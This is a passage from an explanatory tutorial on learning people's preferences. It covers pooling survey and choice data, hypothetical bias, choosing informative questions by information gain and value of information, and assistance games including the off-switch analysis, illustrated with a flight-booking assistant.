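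At least one weight must be the same in both sources, or we can't estimate the scale. The other weights can differ, and each source can have features of its own. This lets a survey supply information that real choices lack.

Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada (1991), in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, give the example of a railway that wanted to know how many people would switch from buses and cars if it ran more trains with high-grade carriages. Only four of its 26 daily trains had these carriages. Those four cost no more to ride than the others and were always full, so ticket sales couldn't show how many more people wanted a seat. The researchers therefore asked bus and car passengers how they would rank their options if there were more of these trains.

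For business trips, the estimated value of an hour of travel time was about $10 using data on actual travel, $3 using the survey and $4 using the pooled model. The estimated scale was 1.33, not reliably different from 1, and no scale could explain a threefold difference in the value of time. The estimates may have differed because the survey data came only from bus and car passengers, who had chosen slower journeys than the rail passengers. Morikawa and colleagues explain that the pooled model reproduced the current number of passengers perfectly because they had built it to do so.

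We can also use pooled data to infer what people believed about their options. In *The use of pooled RP-SP choice data to simultaneously identify alternative attributes*, Biswas, Bhat and Pinjari consider commuters whose expected travel times the analyst doesn't know. A survey states the times, so the analyst can use the answers to estimate how much commuters dislike each minute of travel. Given that estimate, the analyst can infer from their real choices what times they expected.

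Suppose a client values an hour at $30 according to their survey answers, but in real bookings is indifferent between a slower flight and paying $180 more for one that saves eight hours. At $30 an hour, $180 buys six hours, so perhaps they expect the faster flight to save only six. Or they may know that it saves eight hours but value an hour at $22.50 when the money is real. The first conclusion follows only from the method's assumption that the client has the same tastes in both settings.

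The simplest version of pooling treats every answer as independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, and habit may lead people to pick their usual option in a survey too. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, propose a model that allows for both. When they applied it to Australian commuters, they found no reliable difference in scale between survey answers and actual choices, and no reliable effect of people's actual choices on their answers. They suggest that some of the apparent difference in scale may come from differences between people that simpler models leave out.

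### Testing whether the sources agree

Before relying on a pooled model, economists usually test whether the two sources have the same weights. They fit one model to each source separately, then a pooled model, and compare the log-likelihoods:

test statistic = 2 × (L_real + L_survey − L_pooled)

The separate models always fit at least as well as the pooled model because they have more parameters. If the sources really share their weights, pooling should worsen the fit only slightly. With price and time as the only features, the separate models have four parameters and the pooled model has three, counting μ. In that case, if the weights are shared, the statistic should exceed 3.84 only one time in 20.

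We can apply this to the travellers whose purchases value an hour at $20 and whose survey answers value it at $30. Suppose each source has 100 choices about paying $200 to save eight hours and 100 about paying $300:

| | Paid $200 | Paid $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Real purchases | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Survey answers | 69 of 100 | 23 of 100 |

The pooled model gives a value of about $27 per hour, which matches neither source. The test statistic is about 17, so we would reject pooling. With a tenth as much data in the same proportions, the statistic would be only about 1.7, and we would not reject pooling even though the value of an hour is 50% higher in one source than in the other. Failing to reject pooling may therefore just mean that we have too little data to detect the difference.

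More data won't always help. Helveston and colleagues simulated markets in which they knew how much buyers would pay for a feature. In some, the purchase data were biased because buyers cared about a hidden quality that was correlated with price. In others, the survey respondents valued the feature at half or double its true worth. The table shows how often the test rejected pooling in 1,000 simulations of each case, with a threshold that should reject 10% of the time when the sources agree:

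| | Survey value is half the true value | Survey value is correct | Survey value is double the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data unbiased | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| Purchase data biased upwards | 100% | 100% | 12% |

In the bottom right cell, both sources overstate the value by about the same amount. The test only checks whether the sources agree, so it usually passes, even though the pooled estimate is as wrong as the separate ones.

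The test can also reject pooling when pooling would help. In the bottom left cell, the survey value is too low and the purchase estimate is too high, so the pooled estimate is closer to the truth than either. In the bottom middle cell, the accurate survey partly corrects the biased purchase data. The test rejected pooling every time in both cases.

Those simulations gave each buyer a different set of products. When every buyer chose from the same set, the test wrongly rejected pooling the two data sources 81% of the time, even though both were unbiased. The products' hidden qualities then affected all the buyers' choices, so the errors were correlated across buyers, but the test treated the errors as independent. Car sales data often have this structure, because everyone who buys in a given year chooses from much the same models.

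Even when the test passes, the pooled estimate may depend mostly on one source. The source with more information about a weight has more influence on it. A short survey that varies price and time separately can outweigh thousands of purchases in which they rise and fall together. Helveston and colleagues propose reporting the survey's share of the total information for each weight. If the share is close to 1, the estimate relies almost entirely on the survey, and the purchases do little to guard against its errors. They advise analysts to ask first whether each source could be biased, which the test can't show because it takes knowledge of how people made the choices.

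### When people don't do what they say

The main worry about surveys is *hypothetical bias*, the difference between what people say they would do and what they do. People asked directly how much they would pay for something usually name too high a figure. When they choose between described options, the error can go in either direction. They may care less about price because they aren't spending money, or more because the survey draws their attention to it.

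Researchers try to reduce the bias by telling respondents how important honest answers are, or by making them buy one of the options they choose. Some environmental researchers recommend halving hypothetical payments when there are no real purchases to compare them with, according to *What price quitting?*, a study of the cigarette price at which smokers say they would seriously consider trying to quit.

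Data on real choices allow a more careful correction of survey answers. In *Stubbing out hypothetical bias*, Buckell and Hess (2019) used a survey in which 2,031 American smokers and recent quitters each made 12 hypothetical choices between cigarettes, e-cigarettes and neither. The same people also reported what they actually used and paid. The weight on each dollar of price was −0.10 in the survey and −0.07 in the reported behaviour, which gives the survey a scale of 1.43 relative to that behaviour. Buckell and Hess interpret this as people exaggerating their reactions in the survey, though the scale wasn't reliably different from 1.

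The survey also made e-cigarettes look too popular. To correct this, Buckell and Hess adjusted each product's constant, the part of its utility that doesn't depend on the listed features. They added the logarithm of the real market share divided by the predicted share, and repeated this until the two matched. They then forecast what would happen if e-cigarettes turned out to take five years off the average user's life instead of two:

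| Forecast | Cigarettes' share | E-cigarettes' share |
|---|---|---|
| Survey alone | 54.9% → 63.9% | 35.8% → 25.3% |
| With corrected scale | 49.3% → 55.2% | 36.6% → 28.9% |
| With corrected scale and market shares | 65.9% → 69.4% | 20.0% → 15.8% |

The correction cuts the predicted rise in cigarettes' share from 9 percentage points to 3.5, a large difference for a regulator deciding whether to publicise the risk. But nobody has observed the real response to such news, so the study doesn't show whether the corrected forecast is more accurate.

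There are also reasons to doubt the correction itself. The "real" behaviour was self-reported. Price was the only weight the two sources shared, so the pooled model had as many parameters as the two separate ones and fitted exactly as well. The pooling test therefore had nothing to detect, and the study could not have shown whether respondents exaggerated their reaction to health risks more than their reaction to price.

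The direction of the correction depended on which real-world data Buckell and Hess used. In the uncorrected survey model, a 1% rise in the price of e-cigarettes reduced their share by 0.46%. Correcting the model with participants' reported behaviour lowered this figure to 0.32%, but using a published estimate for high school students would have raised it to 0.54%. Buckell and Hess preferred their own data because it covered adults and was more precise.

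Researchers also disagree about which scale values indicate hypothetical bias. Buckell and Hess take a scale above 1 as a sign of it, because respondents overreact. *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada* (2026), which pools real and hypothetical travel choices, treats a scale below 1 as consistent with hypothetical bias, because the answers are noisier. If either result counts as evidence of bias, we can't judge from the scale alone whether a survey is trustworthy.

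Correcting a survey to match behaviour makes more sense for predicting cigarette sales than for deciding how to help someone who says they would quit at $20 a pack and then keeps buying. A smoker's behaviour can be a poor guide to what they value, and *What price quitting?* points out that it is unclear how to correct hypothetical bias for an addictive product.

### Using answers to group similar people

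People's statements about what they would do can be useful even if we don't trust them as predictions. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (Méango, Henry and colleagues, 2025) uses them to find people who are alike in ways the data don't otherwise record. One person might report a 90% chance of accepting a job whatever the wage, while another reports 90% for a high wage and 10% for a low one. Both may overstate their willingness to work, but their answers still show that the second cares more about pay.

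This helps to separate the effect of a circumstance from differences between the people in it. Suppose we want to know whether poor health makes older people stop working. We have 100 people who are keen to retire and 100 who are reluctant, and the keen ones are more often ill:

| | Stopped working, in poor health | Stopped working, in good health |
|---|---|---|
| Keen to retire | 30 of 60 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
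| Reluctant to retire | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Everyone | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |

If we compare everyone together, poor health seems to raise the chance of stopping by 22.5 percentage points. Within each group, keen or reluctant, the difference is only 10 points. Real data don't label people as keen or reluctant, but we can sort people by their earlier answers about when they would stop. Among those who gave the same answers, we then compare the actual decisions of people in poor and good health, and average the results over the whole population.

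Méango and colleagues applied this to an American survey that asked people under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health was good, and how likely if it was poor, then later recorded what happened. The answers implied that poor health would raise the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. The effect estimated from actual decisions was smaller, and sorting people by their answers hardly changed the estimate. Hypothetical bias seems to have been a bigger problem here than hidden differences between people.

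The method assumes that the same traits shape both answers and decisions, and that the answers capture every trait that matters. If two people give identical answers but one has a generous pension they didn't consider when answering, comparing them can still be misleading. When the answers and decisions come from different people, the method gives only a range for the effect. But unlike pooling, it doesn't require the weights to be the same in both sources. A booking service could group clients who answer questions about price and time in similar ways, then use each group's actual bookings to estimate what its members will pay, even if they all exaggerate in their answers.

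## Choosing which questions to ask after watching

Clients of a booking service will answer only a few questions, so each one should teach the assistant as much as possible. The best question depends on what the assistant has already learned from watching them.

After the client in the flight example booked the faster flight, the assistant gave a 79% probability that an hour is worth $50 to them and a 21% probability that it is worth $10. Suppose it now asks them to choose between a $300 flight that takes 20 hours and a $305 flight that takes 19.8 hours. Someone who values an hour at $50 would pick the more expensive flight 51% of the time, and someone who values it at $10 would pick it 49% of the time, so the assistant would learn almost nothing from either answer. If it instead asks them to choose between a $300 flight that takes 30 hours and a $900 flight that takes 12 hours, those percentages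 become 95% and 1.5%, so it would learn much more from the answer.

### From demonstrations to questions

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents DemPref, a method for robots that can both watch people and ask them questions. A person first demonstrates a task, for instance by steering a robot arm. The robot then shows the person pairs of movements and asks which one in each pair is better.

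Demonstrations and questions make up for each other's weaknesses. A demonstration conveys a lot about the task at once, but imprecisely, because an arm with many joints is hard to steer. It may also differ from what the person wants: Bıyık and colleagues cite a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. A person's choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, but the robot can select the options to ask about whatever is still unclear.

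DemPref assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that the reward for a movement ξ is a weighted sum of known features, ω·Φ(ξ). It then works as follows:

1. Collect demonstrations and form a starting belief about the weights, b(ω) ∝ exp(β_D ω·ΣΦ(ξ)) × P(ω), where the sum runs over the demonstrations and P(ω) is the prior.
2. Find the question with the largest information gain minus cost.
3. If that difference is negative, stop.
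4. Otherwise ask the question, multiply the belief in each ω by the logit probability of the person's answer under ω, rescale, and return to step 2.

In most of the experiments, the rationality coefficient was 0.02 for demonstrations (β_D) and 1 for answers, so the robot gave demonstrations much less weight. Economists use a scale parameter for the same purpose when they pool purchase data with survey answers.

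The formula in step 1 leaves out the sum Z over all possible movements, which also depends on the weights and takes most of the computation in maximum entropy IRL. The starting belief therefore favours weights that give the demonstration a high reward, even if other movements would have earned more under those weights.

### Why identical options can look like a good question

Before DemPref, a leading way to choose questions was *volume removal*. Each answer lowers the belief in weights that made the answer unlikely. If we don't rescale afterwards, the total belief shrinks, and volume removal picks the question with the largest expected shrinkage. This amounts to maximising

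1 − Σ P(q)²

where P(q) is the system's probability for answer q. The score is highest when all answers are equally likely. That makes sense if people answer perfectly, because each answer to a two-option question then rules out half of the remaining belief.

But a question whose options are all identical also makes every answer equally likely. Bıyık and colleagues prove that such a question always gets the highest possible score, even though its answer provides no information.

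They replace volume removal with *information gain*, the expected fall in uncertainty about the weights. It equals

H(answer) − average over ω of H(answer given ω)

where H is the entropy in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would be even if we knew their weights. A good question has an answer that the system can't predict but the person finds easy to give.

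The two methods rank these four questions for our client in opposite orders:

| Options | Chance of choosing the dearer flight if an hour is worth $10 | The same if it is worth $50 | Volume removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same flight twice | 50% | 50% | 0.5000 | 0 |
| $300 and 20 hours, or $305 and 19.8 hours | 49% | 51% | 0.4999 | 0.0002 |
| $300 and 20 hours, or $500 and 12 hours | 23% | 88% | 0.379 | 0.24 |
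| $300 and 30 hours, or $900 and 12 hours | 1.5% | 95% | 0.368 | 0.56 |

In the first row, "dearer" refers to one of the two copies of the same flight. For the last question, the assistant's uncertainty about the answer is 0.80 bits and the client's is 0.24 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.56 bits. If the client chooses the dearer flight, the probability that an hour is worth $50 rises from 79% to over 99%. If they choose the cheaper one, it falls to 15%.

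Information gain depends on the same assumptions as the rest of the calculation. Paying $600 to save 18 hours is worthwhile for anyone who values an hour at more than $33, so the last question separates people above that value from people below it. A client who actually values an hour at $25 would pick the cheaper flight 82% of the time, and so would usually look like someone who values it at $10.

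Extreme questions also score well under the logit model. According to the model, asking whether the client would pay $6,000 to save 180 hours would remove all the remaining uncertainty. But no such flights exist, and the answer might be of little use for understanding ordinary trips.

### Watching first

Bıyık and colleagues prove that a system should use passive sources, such as demonstrations, before it starts asking questions. Suppose it can ask only one question. A demonstration provides the same information whether it comes before or after that question. After watching, the system can still ask any question it could have asked before, and it can use what it has learned to choose the one it expects to be most informative. Watching first therefore yields at least as much expected information as asking first.

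This assumes that the demonstration would be the same either way, but answering questions might help someone notice what they care about and then give a better demonstration. The argument also relies on the behavioural model being accurate, since a robot that misinterprets the demonstration will ask about the wrong gaps in its knowledge.

The proof is weaker for several questions. DemPref picks the best next question each time because finding the best whole sequence is computationally intractable. The proof assumes that questions picked this way after the demonstration will be at least as informative as any sequence picked before it, but Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that choosing one question at a time has no such guarantee.

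They also compared the two orders with 100 simulated users, one demonstration and 15 questions. Watching first was slightly but consistently better in all four tasks. Ignoring the demonstration did much more harm than changing the order, especially during the first few questions.

### When to stop asking

Step 3 needs a threshold for how much information a question must be expected to provide to be worth asking. Suppose we set it at 0.1 bits. The $900 question is then worth asking. If the client picks the more expensive flight, only 0.04 bits of uncertainty remain, so no further question can reach the threshold. If they pick the cheaper one, 0.62 bits remain and the assistant should continue.

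Bıyık and colleagues prove that stopping is optimal exactly when no single question would reveal enough to justify asking it. Because the information in answers overlaps, a question reveals, on average, no more after other questions than it would now. So if no single question is worth asking now, no list of questions is either.

This holds for a list fixed in advance, but it can fail when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose half of an airline's clients care only about their seat and the other half only about their meal. Those who care about seats are evenly split between window and aisle, and those who care about meals are evenly split between two dishes. Clients answer at random about whatever they don't care about, so a question about seats or about meals yields 0.5 bits. Asking which of the two matters more also yields 0.5 bits, if people answer that correctly 89% of the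 time. If the burden of each question is set at 0.6 bits, following the rule means asking nothing. But asking what matters and then following up on the answer yields 0.5 + 0.89 = 1.39 bits, which exceeds the combined burden of 1.2 bits.

### Tests in simulation and on a robot arm

To measure the value of starting with a demonstration, Bıyık and colleagues simulated users with known weights in three tasks. They measured how closely the inferred weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones. With one demonstration, ten questions were enough to reach a level of accuracy that otherwise took many more:

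| Task | Questions needed with one demonstration | Questions needed without |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

Starting with three demonstrations instead of one improved the results for driving and landing but made them worse for the robot arm. Good demonstrations were harder to produce for the arm, and three poor ones made the robot more confident in the wrong weights.

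In the first study with real people, 15 participants taught a Fetch robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each participant used both Bayesian IRL, with five demonstrations, and DemPref, with one demonstration and 15 questions. The researchers then tested the arm with the objects in new positions. Participants significantly preferred DemPref, both for how well the robot did the task and as a system to use again. IRL had often put too much weight on avoiding the block, so when the block was closer than in training, the arm didn't try to reach the goal.

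Participants did not find DemPref easier to use, even though many struggled to steer the arm. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and one person found it hard to understand the purpose of the questions. DemPref still chose its questions by volume removal in this study.

A second study compared the two ways of choosing questions, with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 using the real arm. Everyone answered 30 questions, half chosen by each method, in random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In both simulated tasks, they also found the options in these questions indistinguishable less often, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

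Bıyık and colleagues mention later work suggesting that easy questions can make people think the robot hasn't understood things it has already learned.

The idea of combining demonstrations with comparisons is slightly older. In 2018 Borja Ibarz, Jan Leike and others used both to train agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. People demonstrated the games and then compared short clips of the agent's play, and a neural network learned a reward function from the results. In seven games the agents did better than ones that only imitated the demonstrations, and in two they did better than humans. Bıyık and colleagues considered this approach impractical for physical robots, where human data is hard to collect, so they used a simple reward function and chose their questions carefully.

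### One formula for many kinds of evidence

DemPref applies the logit model to demonstrations and to answers, with a different set of options for each. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan generalised this in 2020 under the name *reward-rational choice*. They treat almost anything a person does as a choice from a set of things they could have done, each of which stands for some behaviour by the robot. The probability of an act c is proportional to

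exp(β × expected reward of the behaviour that c stands for)

For a booking assistant, the sets might look like this:

| What the client does | What they could have done | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Books a flight themselves | Book any flight on sale | That flight |
| Picks from a shortlist of two | Pick either | That flight |
| Moves a draft booking to an earlier departure | Make any change, or none | The draft after the change |
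| Cancels a booking in progress | Cancel, or let it go ahead | No trip, or the drafted flight |
| Writes "one stop at most" | Write any other instruction | A random flight that fits the instruction |

The second column affects how much the assistant can learn. Picking a flight from a shortlist of two is evidence only that the client prefers it to one alternative, while booking the same flight from 200 results is evidence that they prefer it to 199 others. Doing nothing can be evidence too. If the client leaves a draft unchanged, the assistant can infer that they probably don't much prefer another flight, provided they knew they could change it.

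Jeon, Milli and Dragan point out that the kind of feedback a person chooses to give is also evidence of what they want. Someone who cancels a draft booking when they could have adjusted it probably thinks it was far from what they wanted.

A single formula makes it easy to add new kinds of evidence, but each kind needs its own option set and its own β. If the assistant gets an option set wrong, it makes the same mistake as an analyst who assumes a client rejected flights that the client never saw.

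### Requesting a whole demonstration

An active system can also ask for demonstrations. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025), the system chooses where a demonstration starts. For example, it could start a simulated drive just before a difficult junction and ask the driver to carry on. Only the starting state changes, and the dynamics stay the same.

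The system uses the demonstrations to plan its own policy. This policy should be *probably approximately correct* (PAC), which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected total reward is less than ε below the best possible. The system doesn't have to infer the whole reward function to achieve this. Once it has inferred that one action is worse than another, it may not need to estimate how much worse.

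Their method, PAC-EIG, therefore seeks information about the system's mistakes. In each state, it compares the action the system would take with every alternative, and labels the system's action as correct, approximately correct or incorrect relative to that alternative. These labels are uncertain, so the system requests the demonstration with the largest expected information gain about them.

Bajgar and colleagues prove that as long as no policy meets the PAC standard, there is some state where watching the expert yields at least a fixed minimum of information. The starting uncertainty is finite, so the process must end. The expected number of demonstrations is at most

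4h|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S| / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor and h is the starting uncertainty. They describe this as the first such guarantee for active IRL with experts who make mistakes. It assumes that the expert follows the logit model with a known β.

The limit is far too loose to use for planning. For a 10-by-10 grid with four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, and both δ and ε set to 0.1, it is about 1.5 trillion demonstrations. In a test on a grid of this size, a variant of PAC-EIG that gives more weight to states the system expects to visit met the same standard within 50 requests, each for the expert's action in a single state. Without the weighting, PAC-EIG did about as well as the best earlier method.

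Another test shows that the problem of identical options can also arise with demonstrations. The grid contained a jail that nobody could leave, so every action there was equally good and the expert acted at random. An earlier method, which requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict, chose the jail every time, and this yielded nothing useful. PAC-EIG and a similar method, which selects demonstrations for information about the reward itself, both led to an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

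### Questions from language models

The methods so far choose among options that someone has already described with numerical features. Language models make it possible to ask about almost anything in ordinary words, but they don't necessarily choose good questions.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose questions and chooses among them by information gain. The language model lists hypotheses about what it is trying to learn, and the method discards any that conflict with earlier answers. The model then suggests questions and estimates how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis. The method uses these probabilities to calculate each question's information gain.

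They illustrate this with the game 20 Questions. If the system is trying to identify a famous man born in the 20th century, the answer to "Is this person European?" might have 0.97 bits of uncertainty, but only 0.17 would remain if we knew who the person was. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" might start with 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, because knowing who someone is rarely tells us which they prefer.

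In the full game, another language model answered the questions. These are the success rates with GPT-4o:

| How the system chose its questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o wrote the next question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-4o reasoned first, then wrote it | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o picked from the proposed questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83% | 63% | 40% |
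| Information gain | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The third and fifth rows differ mainly in how the question is chosen. GPT-4o could propose good questions but often failed to pick the best one. In a second test, the system could ask a simulated user five multiple-choice questions to learn their taste in films. Choosing questions by information gain led to better recommendations, but choosing them by its first term alone, the system's uncertainty about the answer, did no better than letting the model write its own questions.

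In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) use a small statistical model with about 12,000 parameters to choose which questions to ask. Their system, CAPE, learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. If a new user rejects a conversational tone, for example, it infers that they may want formal definitions and asks about those next.

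The researchers simulated users who each cared about two to four of the 15 or so ways in which an answer to a problem could vary. Each system asked five questions, and GPT-4.1 then wrote an answer for the user. On the scale below, 0% is an answer written without knowing anything about the user, and 100% is one written with their full profile. The figures are averages over four subjects:

| System | Score |
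|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), prompted to ask informative questions | 25% |
| The same model, trained by reinforcement learning | 69% |
| No questions, assuming the user is average | 76% |
| CAPE | 81% |

Most of CAPE's score came from knowing what the average user wants, and asking five questions added only about five points. Choosing the questions adaptively mattered even less, since five adaptive questions did about as well as six random ones. The trained language model did worse than asking nothing, partly because it had come to rely on a fixed set of questions. On mathematics problems, it asked every user the same five, whatever they answered.

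Prior knowledge was just as important in *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), which recommends investment portfolios. The system compares the information gain of several types of question, including choices between portfolios, questions about firm rules and questions about which goals matter more. A language model then phrases the question with the highest gain. Tiwari and colleagues measured how far the recommended portfolio fell short of the best one for a simulated investor. After one question, GUIDE's average shortfall was 0.28, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 for two earlier methods. After five questions, GUIDE's shortfall was 0.04.

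A version of GUIDE that could ask only for choices between two portfolios also started at 0.28. The early lead therefore came from the system's general knowledge of investors and how it identified the goals that mattered, and hardly at all from the variety of questions. For two of the five investor types, the simpler version gave better recommendations after 15 questions, because the full system kept asking questions that disturbed an already good estimate. The comparison with earlier methods also favours GUIDE because it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, while they ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

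Simulated users answer more consistently than people do, so tests with human answers are valuable. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used World Values Survey data from people in Britain and the United States, who had each answered about 130 questions on topics such as religion, politics and trust. The system reveals a respondent's recorded answers one at a time and uses them to predict the rest. It picks the question that should be most informative about the answers it has to predict, and stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that from the first.

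On average it stopped after 6% of the questionnaire and kept 94% of the improvement in prediction from using all of a person's answers. Standard adaptive testing, which also picks informative questions, kept at most 42%. But the respondents had already filled in the whole survey, so the study doesn't show how people would answer if the questions came in a different order. The method also predicts what people say, which may differ from what they do.

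### Asking only when the answer could change the decision

A question can be very informative and still not be worth asking. Suppose the assistant must book either the $300 flight that takes 20 hours or the $500 flight that takes 12. With its belief at 79%, it would book the faster one. If an hour is worth only $10 to the client, that mistake costs them $120, because they would pay $200 more to save $80 worth of time. The chance of this is 21%, so the expected loss is $25, and no question can be worth more than that for this booking. The question about the $900 flight is worth $17, because its answer would usually, but not always, prevent the mistake.

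If the faster flight instead costs only $320, the client should take it whether an hour is worth $10 or $50. The same question therefore has zero value for this booking, even though it still yields 0.56 bits.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant built on this principle. A language model lists possible interpretations of a request, simulates how the user would answer a question under each, and estimates how much the answer would improve the assistant's next action. REVOIR asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

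In a test on ambiguous factual questions using GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR was about as accurate as methods based on information gain or on reducing uncertainty to a threshold, but those methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, where the user had unstated wishes such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of them when it had examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

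Increasing GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort without REVOIR didn't have the same effect. The model asked fewer questions, and its accuracy didn't consistently improve. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to compose its answer rather than to check its interpretation of the request.

Asking is also less useful when mistakes are easy to fix. In a version of the factual test where users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions and relied on corrections instead. If a client can cancel a flight for free within a day, it may be better to book one and see whether they object.

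REVOIR has so far been tested only on simulated users, and it plans just one question ahead. It would therefore have the same trouble as DemPref with the airline's clients, because asking whether they care more about seats or meals helps mainly by improving the next question.

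## Learning a person's goals while helping them

In most of the methods so far, the system watches or questions a person first, then acts on what it has inferred. An assistant usually has to learn and help at the same time. The person knows that it is learning and may behave differently as a result, like the music listeners who gave more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations.

### The assistance game

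Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model of this situation, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. It extends a Markov decision process to two players, a person and an assistant, and consists of:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- dynamics that depend on both players' actions
- a set of possible preferences, each written θ
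- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the assistant's
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ

The person knows θ, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over its possible values. At each step both players see the state, act, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ).

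Sharing a person's reward is different from copying it. A robot that watches someone every morning could infer that they want coffee, but it should then make coffee for them, not try to get coffee for itself. The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, although teaching and learning are not part of the definition.

### Why a person might teach

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

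Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. If they were working alone, they would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples infers only that θ is below 0.5, which makes its average estimate 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. The person does better by making one of each:

| Person makes | Robot makes | Reward from the person's items | Reward from the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
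| 2 staples | 90 staples | 1.02 | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1.00 | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 to gain 4.10. In general, two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and the mixed option is worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). Someone working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

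Plain IRL assumes that people act as if no one were learning from them. An observer using it who saw one of each would conclude that θ is exactly 0.5. That mistake is harmless here, because 50 of each is the right response anyway. The same mistake could matter more if someone making coffee opened a cupboard just to show the robot where the spare supplies are. A robot using plain IRL would conclude that the person wanted the cupboard open for its own sake.

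Teaching can help even a robot that uses plain IRL, if the teacher knows how the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated people guiding a robot around a grid, with 500 different reward functions. In one example, an ordinary expert went straight to the better of two good areas and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A teaching demonstration visited both areas. Across the simulations, robots that learned from teaching demonstrations inferred more accurate rewards and chose better policies.

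These simulated teachers knew the robot's algorithm, whereas a real person and assistant would have to work out how to interpret each other. Solving the game is also computationally hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents an exponentially faster method that doesn't require the person to be perfectly rational. Teaching also emerged in the larger problems that this method could solve.

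### Why an uncertain assistant should wait

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues use a simple assistance game to study when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot can act immediately, propose the action and wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off.

We can apply this to the assistant that must book either a $300 flight taking 20 hours or a $500 flight taking 12. It gives a 79% probability that an hour is worth $50 to the client and a 21% probability that it is worth $10. The table shows how much better off the client would be than with the slower flight, assuming they always answer correctly:

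| What the assistant does | An hour is worth $50 | An hour is worth $10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books the faster flight | +$200 | −$120 | +$133 |
| Proposes the faster flight and waits | +$200 | $0 | +$158 |
| Books the slower flight | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Waiting is worth $25 more than booking immediately, because the client will refuse exactly when the faster flight would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the assistant thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result depends on the decision giving information about the person's preferences. Waiting for a lightning strike that was as likely to stop a good action as a bad one would have no such benefit.

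People make mistakes, so waiting isn't always best. If the client gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting is worth about 158 − 183e dollars on average, which is more than $133 only if e is below 14%. If the assistant were 99% sure that an hour is worth $50, waiting would be better only if the client erred less than 0.6% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

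Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR as an assistance game for language models. When the user can correct mistakes, REVOIR treats acting as another way to learn, so it values an action by its immediate benefit plus the expected benefit of acting again after a correction. Unlike the other methods, REVOIR therefore asked fewer questions once users could correct it. In the simulated kitchen, it satisfied about half of the user's wishes even without examples of other users. An assistant that always asked did about as well but used 11 times as many questions.

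Language models don't necessarily behave this way without such a method. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that they can recognise an ambiguous request when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification on their own. Giving them retrieved documents makes them even less likely to ask, whether or not the request is ambiguous.

### When the assistant's assumptions are wrong

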